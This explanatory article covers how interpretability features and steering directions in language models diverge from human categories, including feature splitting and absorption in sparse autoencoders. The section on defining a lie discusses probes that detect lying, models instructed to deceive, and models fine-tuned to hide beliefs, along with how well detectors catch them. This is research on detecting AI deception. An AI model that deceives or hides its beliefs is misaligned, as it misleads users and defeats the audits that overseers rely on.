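# When a model's learned features do not match the human category an editor wants to change

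## Categories, features and edits: the background

Researchers can change what a neural network writes by editing the numbers it computes internally, without changing the prompt. They usually start from a human category, such as birds or deception, find a component of the network that seems to represent it, and strengthen or weaken that component. The component and the category often cover different cases, and the edit works as intended only to the extent that they overlap.

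Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, searched a public collection of features from Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model. Features are learned units that each respond to some kinds of input, and those in the collection carry short automatic labels. One feature in layer 29 is labeled "references to coffee", and an editor who wanted the model to talk less about coffee might well pick it. But the feature did not activate on a passage about espresso, cappuccinos and latte art. It responds to the letters "coff" when they form a token, one of the chunks into which the model's software cuts text. This happens in "coffin", but "coffee" was a single token in that passage. When Ronge and colleagues turned the feature strongly down and had the model finish a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, "coffin" became "casket". They did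 not run the same test on text about coffee drinks, but setting a feature to zero where it is already zero changes nothing. The label does have some basis, because the model completes "My favorite drink is" with coffee when the feature is turned up far enough.

### Directions and superposition

At every layer, the model computes a vector of numbers, called the activation, for each token. In Llama 3.1 8B, this vector has 4,096 entries. The residual stream carries it through the network as a running total that each layer reads and adds to.

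How a category sits in those numbers is an empirical question. The usual working answer is the linear representation hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, made popular: each feature of the input has its own direction in activation space. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write the activation for a text ℓ as

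f(ℓ) = z₁(ℓ)a₁ + z₂(ℓ)a₂ + … + zₘ(ℓ)aₘ

where zᵢ(ℓ) is the value of feature i on that text and aᵢ is its direction. ("Feature" here means a property of the text, such as being about dogs, and not yet a unit that anyone has found.) The best-known evidence is word arithmetic: the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen". If coffee has a direction, an editor can add coffee by adding a vector.

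*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects cases where the hypothesis holds and cases where it fails. Sentiment and the country–capital relation look linear in several models, while the days of the week lie on a circle in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. Results for word arithmetic also vary between tests. One set of word vectors, GloVe, solved 75% of the analogies in one test and under 30% in a larger one. Lee and colleagues conclude that asking whether the hypothesis holds makes sense only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset.

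Neel Nanda and colleagues took a small GPT trained on records of the board game Othello and fitted linear classifiers to its activations. Classifiers that distinguished black stones from white were only 62–75% accurate, while those that distinguished "my stone" from "your stone" reached 99%. The activations encoded the state of the board by player rather than by colour, the category most people would have named first.

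A model also needs far more features than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but for exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were common, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, all five fitted in, arranged as a pentagon. This is superposition, and its price is interference. Suppose a reader measures feature i by taking the inner product of the activation with a vector bᵢ. The result is

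⟨bᵢ, f⟩ = z₁⟨bᵢ, a₁⟩ + z₂⟨bᵢ, a₂⟩ + … + zₘ⟨bᵢ, aₘ⟩

so every active feature whose direction isn't perpendicular to bᵢ leaks into the measurement. The leakage stays tolerable if few features are active at once. Garg and colleagues proved that with at most k active, a number of dimensions on the order of k² log m is enough to store m features and read each one back linearly, to within a fixed error.

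In their framework, the directions for "cat" and "happy" can overlap and both can still be recovered perfectly, provided the vector used to read "cat" is perpendicular to the "happy" direction and the vector used to read "happy" is perpendicular to the "cat" direction. The best vector for detecting a category is therefore not always the right one to push along when editing.

### Sparse autoencoders and their labels

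Nobody hands an editor the list of directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover it from activations alone. It takes an activation x and computes

z = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

The encoder (E, b) turns x into a much longer vector z, and the function σ sets weak entries to zero. The decoder (D, c) rebuilds the activation as x̂. Each entry of z is one feature, and the matching column of D is the direction it contributes. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the training loss as

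L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

Here ‖x − x̂‖² penalises poor reconstruction, ‖z‖₀ counts the active features, and λ sets the penalty for each one. Some SAEs, including the toy ones in Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), *A is for Absorption*, penalise the sum of the absolute values of z's entries instead of the number of active features.

That loss has no term for human categories. If a unit that covers only half of "coffee" gives a lower loss than one that covers all of it, training favours the narrower unit. One well-studied outcome is absorption, in which a general feature does not activate on some members of its category because a more specific feature already represents the information.

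Whoever trains the SAE also chooses the length of z. The SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B have 32,768 features per layer. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions an SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet with 34 million units, of which only about 12 million were live. The paper calls the units "latents" because it is in question whether a unit matches anything the model represents.

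Because there are so many features, labelling is automated. A program gathers text samples, typically those on which a feature fires most strongly, and a second language model writes a short label describing what they have in common. That model then uses the label to predict where the feature will fire on other text, and the label's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) describes the usual check, which is to steer the feature once, at a typical strength, and see whether the output fits the label.

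Before that check, the procedure uses only the inputs that activate a feature, not the feature's effect on the output. Examples that strongly activate a feature can also hide how it behaves at weaker activations. For example, Ronge and colleagues found that a layer-15 feature in Llama 3.1 8B with a label about climate change is active on 96.67% of all tokens.

Jørgensen and Hansen treated each feature as an unnamed classifier and matched it against the tags that users had put on their Stack Exchange posts. In Gemma 2 9B, features chosen this way steered the model almost as well as a fine-tuning baseline on AxBench, a benchmark where SAE features had earlier done badly. Better labels can't explain all of this result, since they also kept only features with a measurable effect on output and tuned the steering strength for each one.

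### Probes and scores

A linear probe is a simple classifier, usually logistic regression, trained on a model's activations to predict whether an input belongs to a category. A k-sparse probe can use only k neurons or features. Chanin and colleagues choose which k to use by first training a probe with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero, then keeping those with the largest weights. If a probe with two features does much better than a probe with one, the second feature contains information about the category that the first lacks.

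Precision is the share of a feature's activations that fall inside the category, and recall is the share of the category on which the feature fires. Take 100 passages about coffee mixed into a larger pile. A feature fires on 50 passages, 40 of them about coffee. Its precision is 40/50, or 0.8, and its recall is 40/100, or 0.4. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

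which comes to about 0.53 here. The harmonic mean stays low unless both numbers are high. A feature that scores well on only one of them probably tracks a broader or narrower category than the one in the label, as Jørgensen and Hansen point out, or something close to it in meaning.

A good probing score shows that the information is present, but an editor also needs to know whether the model uses it. Many properties are linearly readable even in untrained networks with random weights. The trained models that Shi and colleagues review include the Pythia models, where single neurons detect French text. Removing one such neuron raised the prediction loss on French text by 8% in the 70-million-parameter model but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter one, so the larger model relied much less on its neuron to predict French.

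### Kinds of edit

**Steering** adds a multiple of a direction to the activation, usually at every token:

h′ = h + c·w/‖w‖

The strength c has no common scale across models. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen went up to 1,000 in Qwen3-1.7B and to 10 in Llama 3.1 8B, because activations in the two models differ that much in length. In a variant called clamping, the editor uses the SAE to compute z, overwrites one entry with a chosen value, decodes the result, and adds back whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, so that only the chosen feature changes.

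**Ablation** means clamping a feature to zero. It has an effect only where the feature was active, so it doesn't affect members of the category that the feature misses. Adding a negative multiple of the feature's direction affects those members too, along with everything else in the text.

**Erasing a direction** removes all of the activation's component along a unit vector u:

h′ = h − ⟨h, u⟩u

Projecting out a direction removes the whole component along it, whichever features contributed to it, so under superposition neighbouring categories lose something as well. Chanin and colleagues applied the same projection to a single feature in Gemma-2-2B. After they removed the "starts with S" direction from a feature for the word "short", ablating the rest of the feature no longer had a significant effect on the model's answer about the first letter.

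**Changing weights** alters the network itself. Fine-tuning continues training on chosen examples, and LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources by training only small add-on matrices. The editor defines the category through the training examples rather than by picking a feature.

### How a feature can relate to a category

Suppose an editor has the category "birds" in mind. A feature could stand in any of these relations to it.

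| Relation | Everyday example | Precision and recall |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Fires on every bird, penguins included, and on nothing else | Both high |
| Too narrow | Fires on songbirds and misses penguins and hens | High precision, low recall |
| Too broad | Fires on animals of every kind | Low precision, high recall |
| Split | Songbirds, birds of prey and poultry each have their own feature | High precision and low recall for each, both high together |
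| Correlate | Fires on talk of nests and garden feeders | Can be high on one dataset and low on another |

Perfect matches are hard to find. A coffee feature in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B comes fairly close. In tests by Ronge and colleagues, it fired on "coffee" and "espresso", and on German and Japanese translations of the same passage, but not on "ristretto" or "crema". A layer-27 feature labeled "words related to coffee" is much too narrow, since it responded only to "frappuccino" and "arabica" among the terms they tried.

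A narrow feature viewed alone looks the same as one piece of a split category. An editor can tell them apart only by searching for the other pieces, for example with a k-sparse probe. The distinction matters because ablating one piece leaves the rest in place. Ronge and colleagues cite an example from Claude 3 Sonnet, where San Francisco had one feature in an SAE with a million units and eleven in an SAE with 34 million.

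Whether a feature is too broad depends partly on the category an editor wants to change. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025), a study of SAEs in a vision model, reports a feature that fires mostly on images of several kinds of gull. This feature is close to ideal for removing gulls but too broad for removing a single species. Another feature in the same model responds to a head and throat marking shared by different classes of image, so it does not follow species boundaries.

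Correlates are the easiest to mistake for a match because they behave like one on ordinary text. The layer-18 feature in Llama 3.1 8B labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" fires on "cup of coffee", but it also fires on "cup of poison" and does not fire on "coffee" by itself. Directions computed from labelled examples have the same weakness. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that a direction from a limited set of contrasting examples can pick up whatever else occurred alongside the concept. If every polite sentence in the examples is also long, the "politeness" direction will partly represent length.

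## How a human category is specified, and how closely models follow it

Whether a feature is too narrow or too broad depends on where the editor sets the category's boundary. The editor can name the category and rely on ordinary usage, write a rule, take the members from a taxonomy such as WordNet (a database that arranges words from general to specific), label examples, or write prompts that contrast the category with its opposite. These methods often select different cases, even when the editor uses the same word for the category each time.

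### What counts as a lie

Under the standard rule in philosophy and social science, a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to deceive, whether or not it is actually false. In *The Truth about Lying*, Turri and Turri tested whether ordinary usage follows this rule. In their story, federal agents ask Jacob where his friend Mary is. He thinks she is at her brother's house, so he tells them she is at the grocery store, and by chance she is there.

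Under the standard rule, Jacob lied. When participants could answer only yes or no, 78.3% agreed that he had lied (or, in another wording of the question, that he had not told the truth). When a second group chose among four descriptions, 88% said that he tried to lie and failed, and only 5% said that he succeeded in telling a lie. So an editor who relies on ordinary usage to define lying still has to decide how to ask people about it.

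The labelled examples in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) define a lie differently. The study trains lie-detecting probes on transcripts in which a user asks a model whether a statement is true. A reply is labelled a lie if the system prompt told the model to deceive and the model misjudged a statement that it otherwise judges correctly. Jacob's answer would not qualify, because it was correct. A model's false claim of ignorance to a user who has stated a harmful intention would not qualify either. The study treats this as another type of lie and uses it to test whether the probes generalise.

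*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives its direction for "lying" from sentences that a language model writes when prompted for unmistakable examples. The prompt suggests "clearly false statements", such as claims of impossible events. That description covers tall tales, which the speaker may not expect anyone to believe, but not plausible, well-hidden lies.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) shows that such choices can undermine an experiment. The paper defines a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. A model fine-tuned to call the sky green is therefore lying only if it still believes the sky is not green. It might instead have come to believe the claim, or it might produce the sentence as a reflex. Cooney et al. examined seven families of models trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs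 they were supposed to be lying about. Some datasets of supposed lies may therefore contain few statements that meet the paper's definition.

They then trained 13 models whose written reasoning did reveal the hidden belief. Detectors that used activations or output probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81–0.85 on lies that models were prompted to tell, but 0.50–0.65 on the models trained to lie (chance is 0.5). This may be because the detectors partly track obedience to an instruction to deceive.

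"Toxic" has the same problem. According to *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025), the Perspective API, which scores comments, covers anything rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. Some datasets cover only attacks on identity groups, which would leave out an insult about someone's cooking. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025) found no definition at all in 23 of 135 hate speech datasets.

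A written definition helps only if it contains enough detail. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.4 applied six definitions of each of several categories to 392 conversations from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. For hate speech, any two sets of labels differed on 3–20 conversations per thousand. They differed more on harassment, and most on non-violent crime. For both of these categories, condensing a much longer definition into a paragraph substantially changed the labels. HarmBench has no hate speech category, so few of the conversations may contain any, which may partly explain the close agreement on hate speech.

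### Prototypes and disputed members

A better definition can't always fix this, because many human categories don't have sharp boundaries. By the time Medin, Wattenmaker and Hampson reviewed the question, most psychologists had concluded that natural concepts depend on characteristic features, which members tend to have but don't have to. On the older, classical view, every member of a category has all the features on a list, and nothing else has them all. The textbook chapter *5.2 Nature of Categories* gives the example of defining a dog as "a four-legged animal that barks", which excludes a dog that has lost her bark with age.

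Eleanor Rosch's work on prototypes explains why some members of a category seem better examples than others. According to Rosch and Mervis, an item is typical if it shares many features with other members of its category and few with members of other categories. Robins fly, sing and nest in trees, as many birds do. Penguins swim expertly and have wings like fins, which makes them less typical.

Penguins are atypical birds but still birds, so low typicality doesn't by itself make membership doubtful. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, tested membership directly by asking thirty students, in two sessions, whether each of 540 items belonged to a named category. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber isn't, but on items of intermediate typicality, such as bookends, they disagreed with one another and often changed their own answers between sessions.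 According to the textbook chapter, the rate of changed answers on borderline items was as high as 22%.

Hampton's *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* reanalysed these data and found that the chance of a "yes" rises with typicality along a threshold curve. Some items departed from the curve systematically, partly because unfamiliarity and loose associations also affect how typical an item seems. An editor can therefore expect people to agree much more about the centre of a category than about its boundary.

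### What annotator disagreement implies

Labelled datasets usually conceal the disputed cases, because researchers replace the individual votes with the majority's answer. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, contrast two ways of treating the votes. Older statistical models assume that each item i has one true label zᵢ, and explain the answer yᵢⱼ of annotator j through

p(yᵢⱼ | zᵢ, aⱼ)

where aⱼ describes that annotator's reliability. Any disagreement is then error by assumption. Some newer models instead predict p(y | xᵢ), the spread of answers that a population would give to text xᵢ. In such a model, a 60–40 split can be the right answer.

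Some disagreement among annotators is noise, but not all of it. Xu and Jurgens cite a study of four language tasks in which annotators were inconsistent about 25% of the time. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites research in which people judged whether one sentence follows from another, and their disagreement persisted as more ratings came in. Disagreement can also depend on annotators' backgrounds and attitudes. Members of a community label gang-related language differently from academic annotators, and judgments of toxicity correlate with annotators' political and racial attitudes. Demographic differences explain much less of the disagreement in tasks such as rating word similarity.

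When people disagree about a category, there may be no single correct boundary for a feature to match. Suppose five annotators vote on a set of posts and a majority calls 100 of them toxic, 20 by three votes to two. A feature that fires on the other 80 has a recall of 0.8, and two of the five annotators voted "not toxic" on each post it misses. A feature that missed only 20 posts that all five annotators called toxic would have the same recall but be a much worse match. An editor can distinguish these features only if the individual votes are still available.

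### Agreement on broad groupings

Language models reproduce the main human groupings fairly well. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, digitised ratings from the classic studies by Rosch and by McCloskey and Glucksberg, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories. They extracted vectors for the items from more than 40 models and used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort them into as many clusters as there were human categories. They then compared the clusters with the human categories using adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for chance overlap and 1 for identical groupings. Vectors from the models' input layers averaged about 0.45, and the best layers reached about 0.55. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, which matched or exceeded the scores of models a hundred times larger.

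Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, report a closer match. They gave Llama 3 70B descriptions paired with the words they describe, followed by a new description, and took the model's internal vector for the new concept. With 24 examples in the prompt, they used these vectors to place objects in the correct human category 90.6% of the time, compared with 77.9% for FastText, a set of fixed word vectors. The two studies are not directly comparable, because Xu and colleagues supplied the categories, while the other study used clustering to find them.

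Models also match people better on typical members of a category. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, asked 77 open models which of two objects was more like a third, collecting 35,000 answers from each. They used the answers to map the similarities among 128 objects for each model, then compared each map with one based on human judgments. Typical and concrete items were closer to their positions on the human map, while words with several meanings were further away. Models trained to follow instructions matched people better than models without that training.

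### Typicality and finer distinctions

Results within categories are weaker and depend heavily on the measure. Shani and colleagues tested whether a word's distance from its category name follows human typicality ratings, so that "robin" lies closer to "bird" than "penguin" does. The correlation was below 0.2 for most models, and even lower in the layers that grouped items best.

This test is narrow because it compares the vector for an item with the vector for the category's name. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues, 2025) reports that when researchers asked ChatGPT to rate typicality, its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.60–0.64. Xu and colleagues used their Llama vectors to predict graded judgments, such as how fast people consider various animals, and found a median correlation of 0.817 across 52 combinations of category and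 property. A model can evidently contain graded information that the distance to a category name doesn't capture. The same vectors were less good at predicting which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out. The predictions were right 52.4% of the time, against a ceiling of 67.7% set by how often people agree with each other, and were wrong most often where people had relied on colour or texture.

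When asked for an example of a category, models give the most typical one more often than people do. In *The One-Word Census* (2026), "oak" makes up 95% of the answers that 105 models gave for a tree, but only 31% of people's first answers. For a fruit, 14% of people said "orange" first, but only 3 of 828 model answers were "orange". The human figures come from American undergraduates in about 2004, and a broader population would probably give more varied answers. Part of the gap may arise because a model that usually outputs its likeliest answer will vary less than its internal ranking of answers would suggest.

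Narrow subcategories cause a different kind of error. Pedrotti and colleagues asked 365 Italian speakers to list kinds of dog, pasta and other everyday things, across 187 categories, and gave several models the same task. Llama 3.1 70B did best, but only 82% of its answers appeared in a large collection of Italian text. Some of the rest were invented names that followed the form of real ones, such as "red California fir". Averaged over all models, 85% of the answers for foods appeared in that collection, but only 52% of those for plants did.

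Larger models tend to match people more closely, though not on every dimension of meaning. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) compares ten dimensions and finds that animacy stands out most in the models and space in people.

Even when a model's features closely match human categories, it can be difficult to edit one without changing others. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, used pairs of opposites to build directions for 32 scales, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard. In Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B, the positions of 360 words along these directions correlated with ratings by 1,750 Americans, with correlations ranging from 0.3 to just over 0.8 depending on the scale. Scales that went together in people's ratings also had similar directions in the models, so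 steering a word along one scale moved it along related ones. For instance, pushing "piano" towards "beautiful" also makes it "softer".

How well a feature matches a human category may also depend on context. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) found that, across 23 models, changing the surrounding prompt moved each word's vector in its own direction. The strongest single direction explained only 7–15% of this movement. The paper treats steering with one vector as a useful approximation that discards meaningful structure, so a match found in one kind of text may not hold in another.

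### When a different boundary matters

A model can draw a category boundary in an unusual place without being wrong. The Othello model's division into "my stones" and "your stones" suits a player better than black and white. Human boundaries also change, as when astronomers reclassified Pluto in 2006 although Pluto itself had not changed. A capable model also need not be especially human-like. Studdiford and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 matched human similarity judgments less well than some open models with much lower benchmark scores. Across the open models, however, the match to human judgments correlated at 0.74 with scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, so the two usually improve together.

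Shani and colleagues go further and argue that models organise concepts more efficiently than people do. Their measure adds two quantities, and a lower total means greater efficiency. The first is how much an item's cluster reveals about which item it is, which is lowest when all items are in one cluster. The second is how widely the vectors spread within clusters. The models' clusters have a lower total than human categories, but k-means chooses clusters to reduce the spread within them, so the method itself produces some of the advantage. The measure also did not predict performance on MMLU, a broad knowledge test.

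How much a mismatch matters depends on the purpose of the edit. An editor who wants a model to talk less about furniture can ignore a disputed case such as bookends. But disputed cases matter when enforcing a moderation policy, because the policy's definition determines whether the edit has worked.

Cooney and colleagues draw a similar distinction for lie detectors. A detector that responds to misbehaviour in general can be useful as one of several auditing tools, but it can't support a claim that a model almost certainly does not believe it has a particular goal. That claim requires a signal tied to the model's beliefs. Similarly, suppressing a "lying" direction built from impossible claims could make a model produce fewer such claims without making it deceive less often.

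## One category spread over several features

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues used first letters to test how completely SAE features cover a category. Whether a word starts with L is unambiguous, so if a feature misses some of the L words, disagreement among annotators can't be the reason. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. Each prompt listed some words with their first letters and ended with a new word, whose first letter the model had to give. As the standard for comparison, they trained a linear probe on the activations at that word.

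The SAE features did worse than the probe, by an amount that varied widely between SAEs. Sometimes several features each covered part of a letter's cases, in a division that a person would recognise. This is called feature splitting. In other cases, one feature seemed to cover the whole letter but missed some cases, which Chanin and colleagues traced to absorption.

### Splitting

In one layer-0 SAE with about 16,000 features, two features correspond to the letter L. One fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and the other on tokens that start with an uppercase "L".

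A k-sparse probe revealed the split: adding the second feature raised its F1 score by about 0.08, while each later feature added less than 0.01. For the letter N, which had not split, no additional feature added as much as 0.01. Chanin and colleagues therefore count a split whenever one more feature raises F1 by over 0.03, and they found that any threshold between 0.01 and 0.05 works well. By this measure, splitting is more common in SAEs with fewer active features per token.

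Chanin and colleagues don't consider this kind of split a serious problem, since the pieces are easy to find and an editor may even prefer them separate. The split causes more difficulty when no general feature is left. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of punctuation, which can break into features for commas, periods and question marks with no feature for punctuation in general. The model may still use the general category. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues point out in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) that the category's direction is then only a component of each narrow feature's direction, because every comma is also a punctuation mark. To edit punctuation by changing features, an editor would have to find all the pieces.

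### Why training favours absorption

Absorption follows from the penalty that makes an SAE sparse. Suppose a parent property, "starts with S", is present in 25% of inputs, and a child property, "is the word *short*", is present in 5%. The child never occurs without the parent. If their directions in activation space are perpendicular unit vectors p and c, the activation is p for 20% of inputs, p + c for 5%, and zero for the rest.

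The SAE has two features to spend on these inputs, and it pays a penalty equal to the sum of their values. The feature directions in the decoder must have length 1, since otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the values. The solution an editor would want has one feature with direction p and another with direction c. The alternative keeps the parent feature but replaces the child feature with a merged one, whose direction is

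(p + c)/√2

Dividing p + c by √2 gives the merged feature's direction a length of 1. When the child is present, the merged feature takes the value √2 and reconstructs p + c by itself, so the parent feature can stay at zero.

| Input | Share of inputs | Separate features | Merged feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 20% | parent = 1 | parent = 1 |
| p + c | 5% | parent = 1, child = 1 | parent = 0, merged = √2 |
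| zero | 75% | both zero | both zero |

Both solutions rebuild every input perfectly, but their expected penalties differ:

separate: 0.25 × 1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.30

merged: 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × √2 ≈ 0.271

Merging saves about a tenth of the penalty because the path from zero to p + c has length 2 along two sides of a unit square, but only √2 along the diagonal. The parent feature now fires on 20 of every 25 inputs that contain the parent, so it misses 20% of them, while its precision remains perfect.

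To produce that gap, the encoder has to stop the parent feature from firing when the child is present. It can do so by taking the inner product of the input with p − c, which is 1 for the input p and 0 for p + c. The parent feature's decoder direction is still p. An absorbed parent feature therefore has different encoder and decoder directions, which matters for editing.

Training can reach the merged solution gradually. Suppose that the second feature takes over only a fraction δ of the parent's direction. On inputs that contain the child, the penalty is then

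(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

This falls steadily from 2 to √2 as δ goes from 0 to 1, so every small step towards absorption lowers the loss. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove the same result in *C2R* for parents and children of any strength. Chanin and colleagues let the merged direction be longer than 1 in their proof, which makes the saving larger and brings the penalty down to 0.25.

Limiting the number of active features in an SAE creates the same incentive. Representing p + c takes two active units with separate features but only one with the merged feature. In a TopK SAE, which allows a fixed number of active features per input, merging frees a slot for another feature, which improves reconstruction elsewhere.

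### Absorption in a toy model

Chanin and colleagues tested the argument on artificial data with these same frequencies. They made four perpendicular features in a 50-dimensional space, one present in 25% of inputs and the other three in 5% each, and trained an SAE with four units. The SAE recovered all four features when they occurred independently. They then changed only one condition, so that one of the rarer features occurred only when the common one did. The SAE learned the merged solution for that pair and still recovered the two independent features correctly. A similar experiment with a BatchTopK SAE, which sets the average number of active features instead of penalising their values, also produced absorption.

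Real properties vary in strength, which weakens the effect. A merged feature contains parent and child in a fixed proportion, so the SAE has to correct the mixture when the true proportion changes. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary, the parent feature had a value of 0.22 instead of 1 on inputs where parent and child were both at full strength. The value fell to 0.12 at a parent strength of 0.9, and the feature was off at 0.75. They call this partial absorption. It also appeared, more weakly, when the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time. The parent feature then had a value of 0.67 when both were present. An editor who checks only whether a feature is active would not notice that it is far weaker on some members than on others.

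### The missing word "short"

In a layer-3 sparse autoencoder (SAE) for Gemma-2-2B, one feature looks like a good detector for words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It doesn't fire on "short", although a probe classifies the word correctly and the model can spell it. Another feature, which responds to variants of "short" such as "SHORT", fires on it instead.

To find out which feature the model relied on, Chanin and colleagues set each active feature to zero in turn at the word "short". They measured how far the correct letter's score fell relative to the average score of the other letters. Removing the "short" feature lowered this relative score by more than 6, while no other feature had an effect above 0.5.

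The feature's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main feature's. But it fires about five times as strongly on "short" as the main feature does on other words, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction to the activation.

A feature for "short" presumably carries other information about the word, and ablating the feature removes that too. But the projection test described earlier showed that the feature's component along the "starts with S" direction caused the effect.

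### How common absorption is

Chanin and colleagues turned this case study into a measure, the absorption rate. For each letter, they first use a k-sparse probe to find the main feature, or all the main features if the letter has split. They then collect the words that the linear probe gets right but on which none of those features fires, and run an ablation test on each one. A word counts as absorbed if the feature with the largest effect passes two checks: its direction has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1. The rate is

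absorption rate = absorbed words / words of that letter that the probe classifies correctly

Every SAE tested showed some absorption, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and others trained for the study on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate rises with the number of features in the dictionary, which gives the SAE more narrow features that can take over parts of a general one. It also rises when fewer features are active per token on average. It differs widely between letters and follows no obvious pattern across layers.

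The sparsest SAEs tended to learn letter features with high precision but low recall, and the least sparse tended to do the reverse, so allowing more active features does not simply solve the problem. The best setting also depended on the letter. Features for "z" did best at the sparsest setting, while those for some other letters did best with 30–50 active features.

The rate probably underestimates absorption because it ignores partial absorption and cases where several features share the absorbed information. The measurement also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then the model has moved the letter information to the position where it will write the answer, so ablating features at the original word has little effect. Other versions of the measurement skip ablation and calculate how much each feature contributes along the probe's direction. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders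 for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does this with GPT-2. It counts a case as full absorption if the main features are practically zero and one other feature supplies at least 40% of the activation's component along the probe. It applies this test to families of concepts as well as letters.

Absorption also affects categories that are less unusual than spelling. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs of several sizes on a small language model trained on children's stories. In the SAE with 300 features, one feature fired on "she", "her", "girl" and girls' names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In the SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", which had their own features.

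"Absorption" can also refer to nearly the opposite process. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use it for a dictionary that drops the specific features and keeps only the general one, such as "fruit" in place of "apple", "banana" and "pear". They consider inputs with k children present, each consisting of the parent direction plus a part of its own with length α. Using a feature for each child costs λk, where λ is the price of an active feature. Using the parent alone costs λ plus a reconstruction error of α²k. The parent alone is therefore cheaper when

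λ ≥ α²k/(k − 1)

For α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 with two children present and 0.33 with four. With only one child present, no penalty is high enough. So a single word like "short" creates no pressure of this kind, but an activation that represents several fruits at once might.

In simulations, Zhang and colleagues found that the switch between the two codes came within 15% of the predicted value in all 30 settings. SAEs that they trained on the same kind of data matched the prediction less exactly, in 12 of 16 settings. They also found more indirect evidence in SAEs for Pythia-160m, where parent and child directions had the expected relation for groups of words from WordNet. They developed the statistic they used here after their preregistered measure turned out to depend mostly on the number of children in a group, but they finalized it before testing it on unseen groups.

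### Matryoshka SAEs and other remedies

An editor who chooses a smaller dictionary to reduce absorption faces a different problem, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls hedging. If an SAE has room for the parent but not for the child, it can reduce its reconstruction error by mixing some of the child into the parent feature. In a toy SAE with a single unit, the unit's similarity to the child direction was about a quarter of its similarity to the parent direction. On Gemma-2-2B, the paper reports hedging in all the dictionaries tested, which ranged from 128 to 65,536 features, with much more in those of 4,096 features or fewer.

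Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and colleagues named after the Russian nesting dolls, try to keep general and specific features in one large dictionary. Training puts the features in a fixed order and requires several opening stretches of the list to rebuild the activation without the rest:

L = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖²

Here x̂₁ is the reconstruction from the shortest stretch and x̂ₙ the one from the whole dictionary. For Gemma-2-2B, Bussmann and colleagues used 65,536 features and stretches of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. Suppose that "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 features and "short" comes much later. If the S feature doesn't fire on "short", the first reconstruction loses the S direction, because the "short" feature isn't there to supply it. The new loss penalizes this omission, which the ordinary loss did not.

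With an average of 40 active features per token, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05 on letters, compared with 0.49 for an otherwise similar BatchTopK SAE. It needed one feature per letter on average, while the BatchTopK SAE needed three. The Matryoshka SAE explained slightly less of the variance in the activations (70% instead of 72%) and took about 50% longer to train. According to Shi and colleagues, absorption in SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs, generally gets worse as dictionaries grow, except in Matryoshka SAEs.

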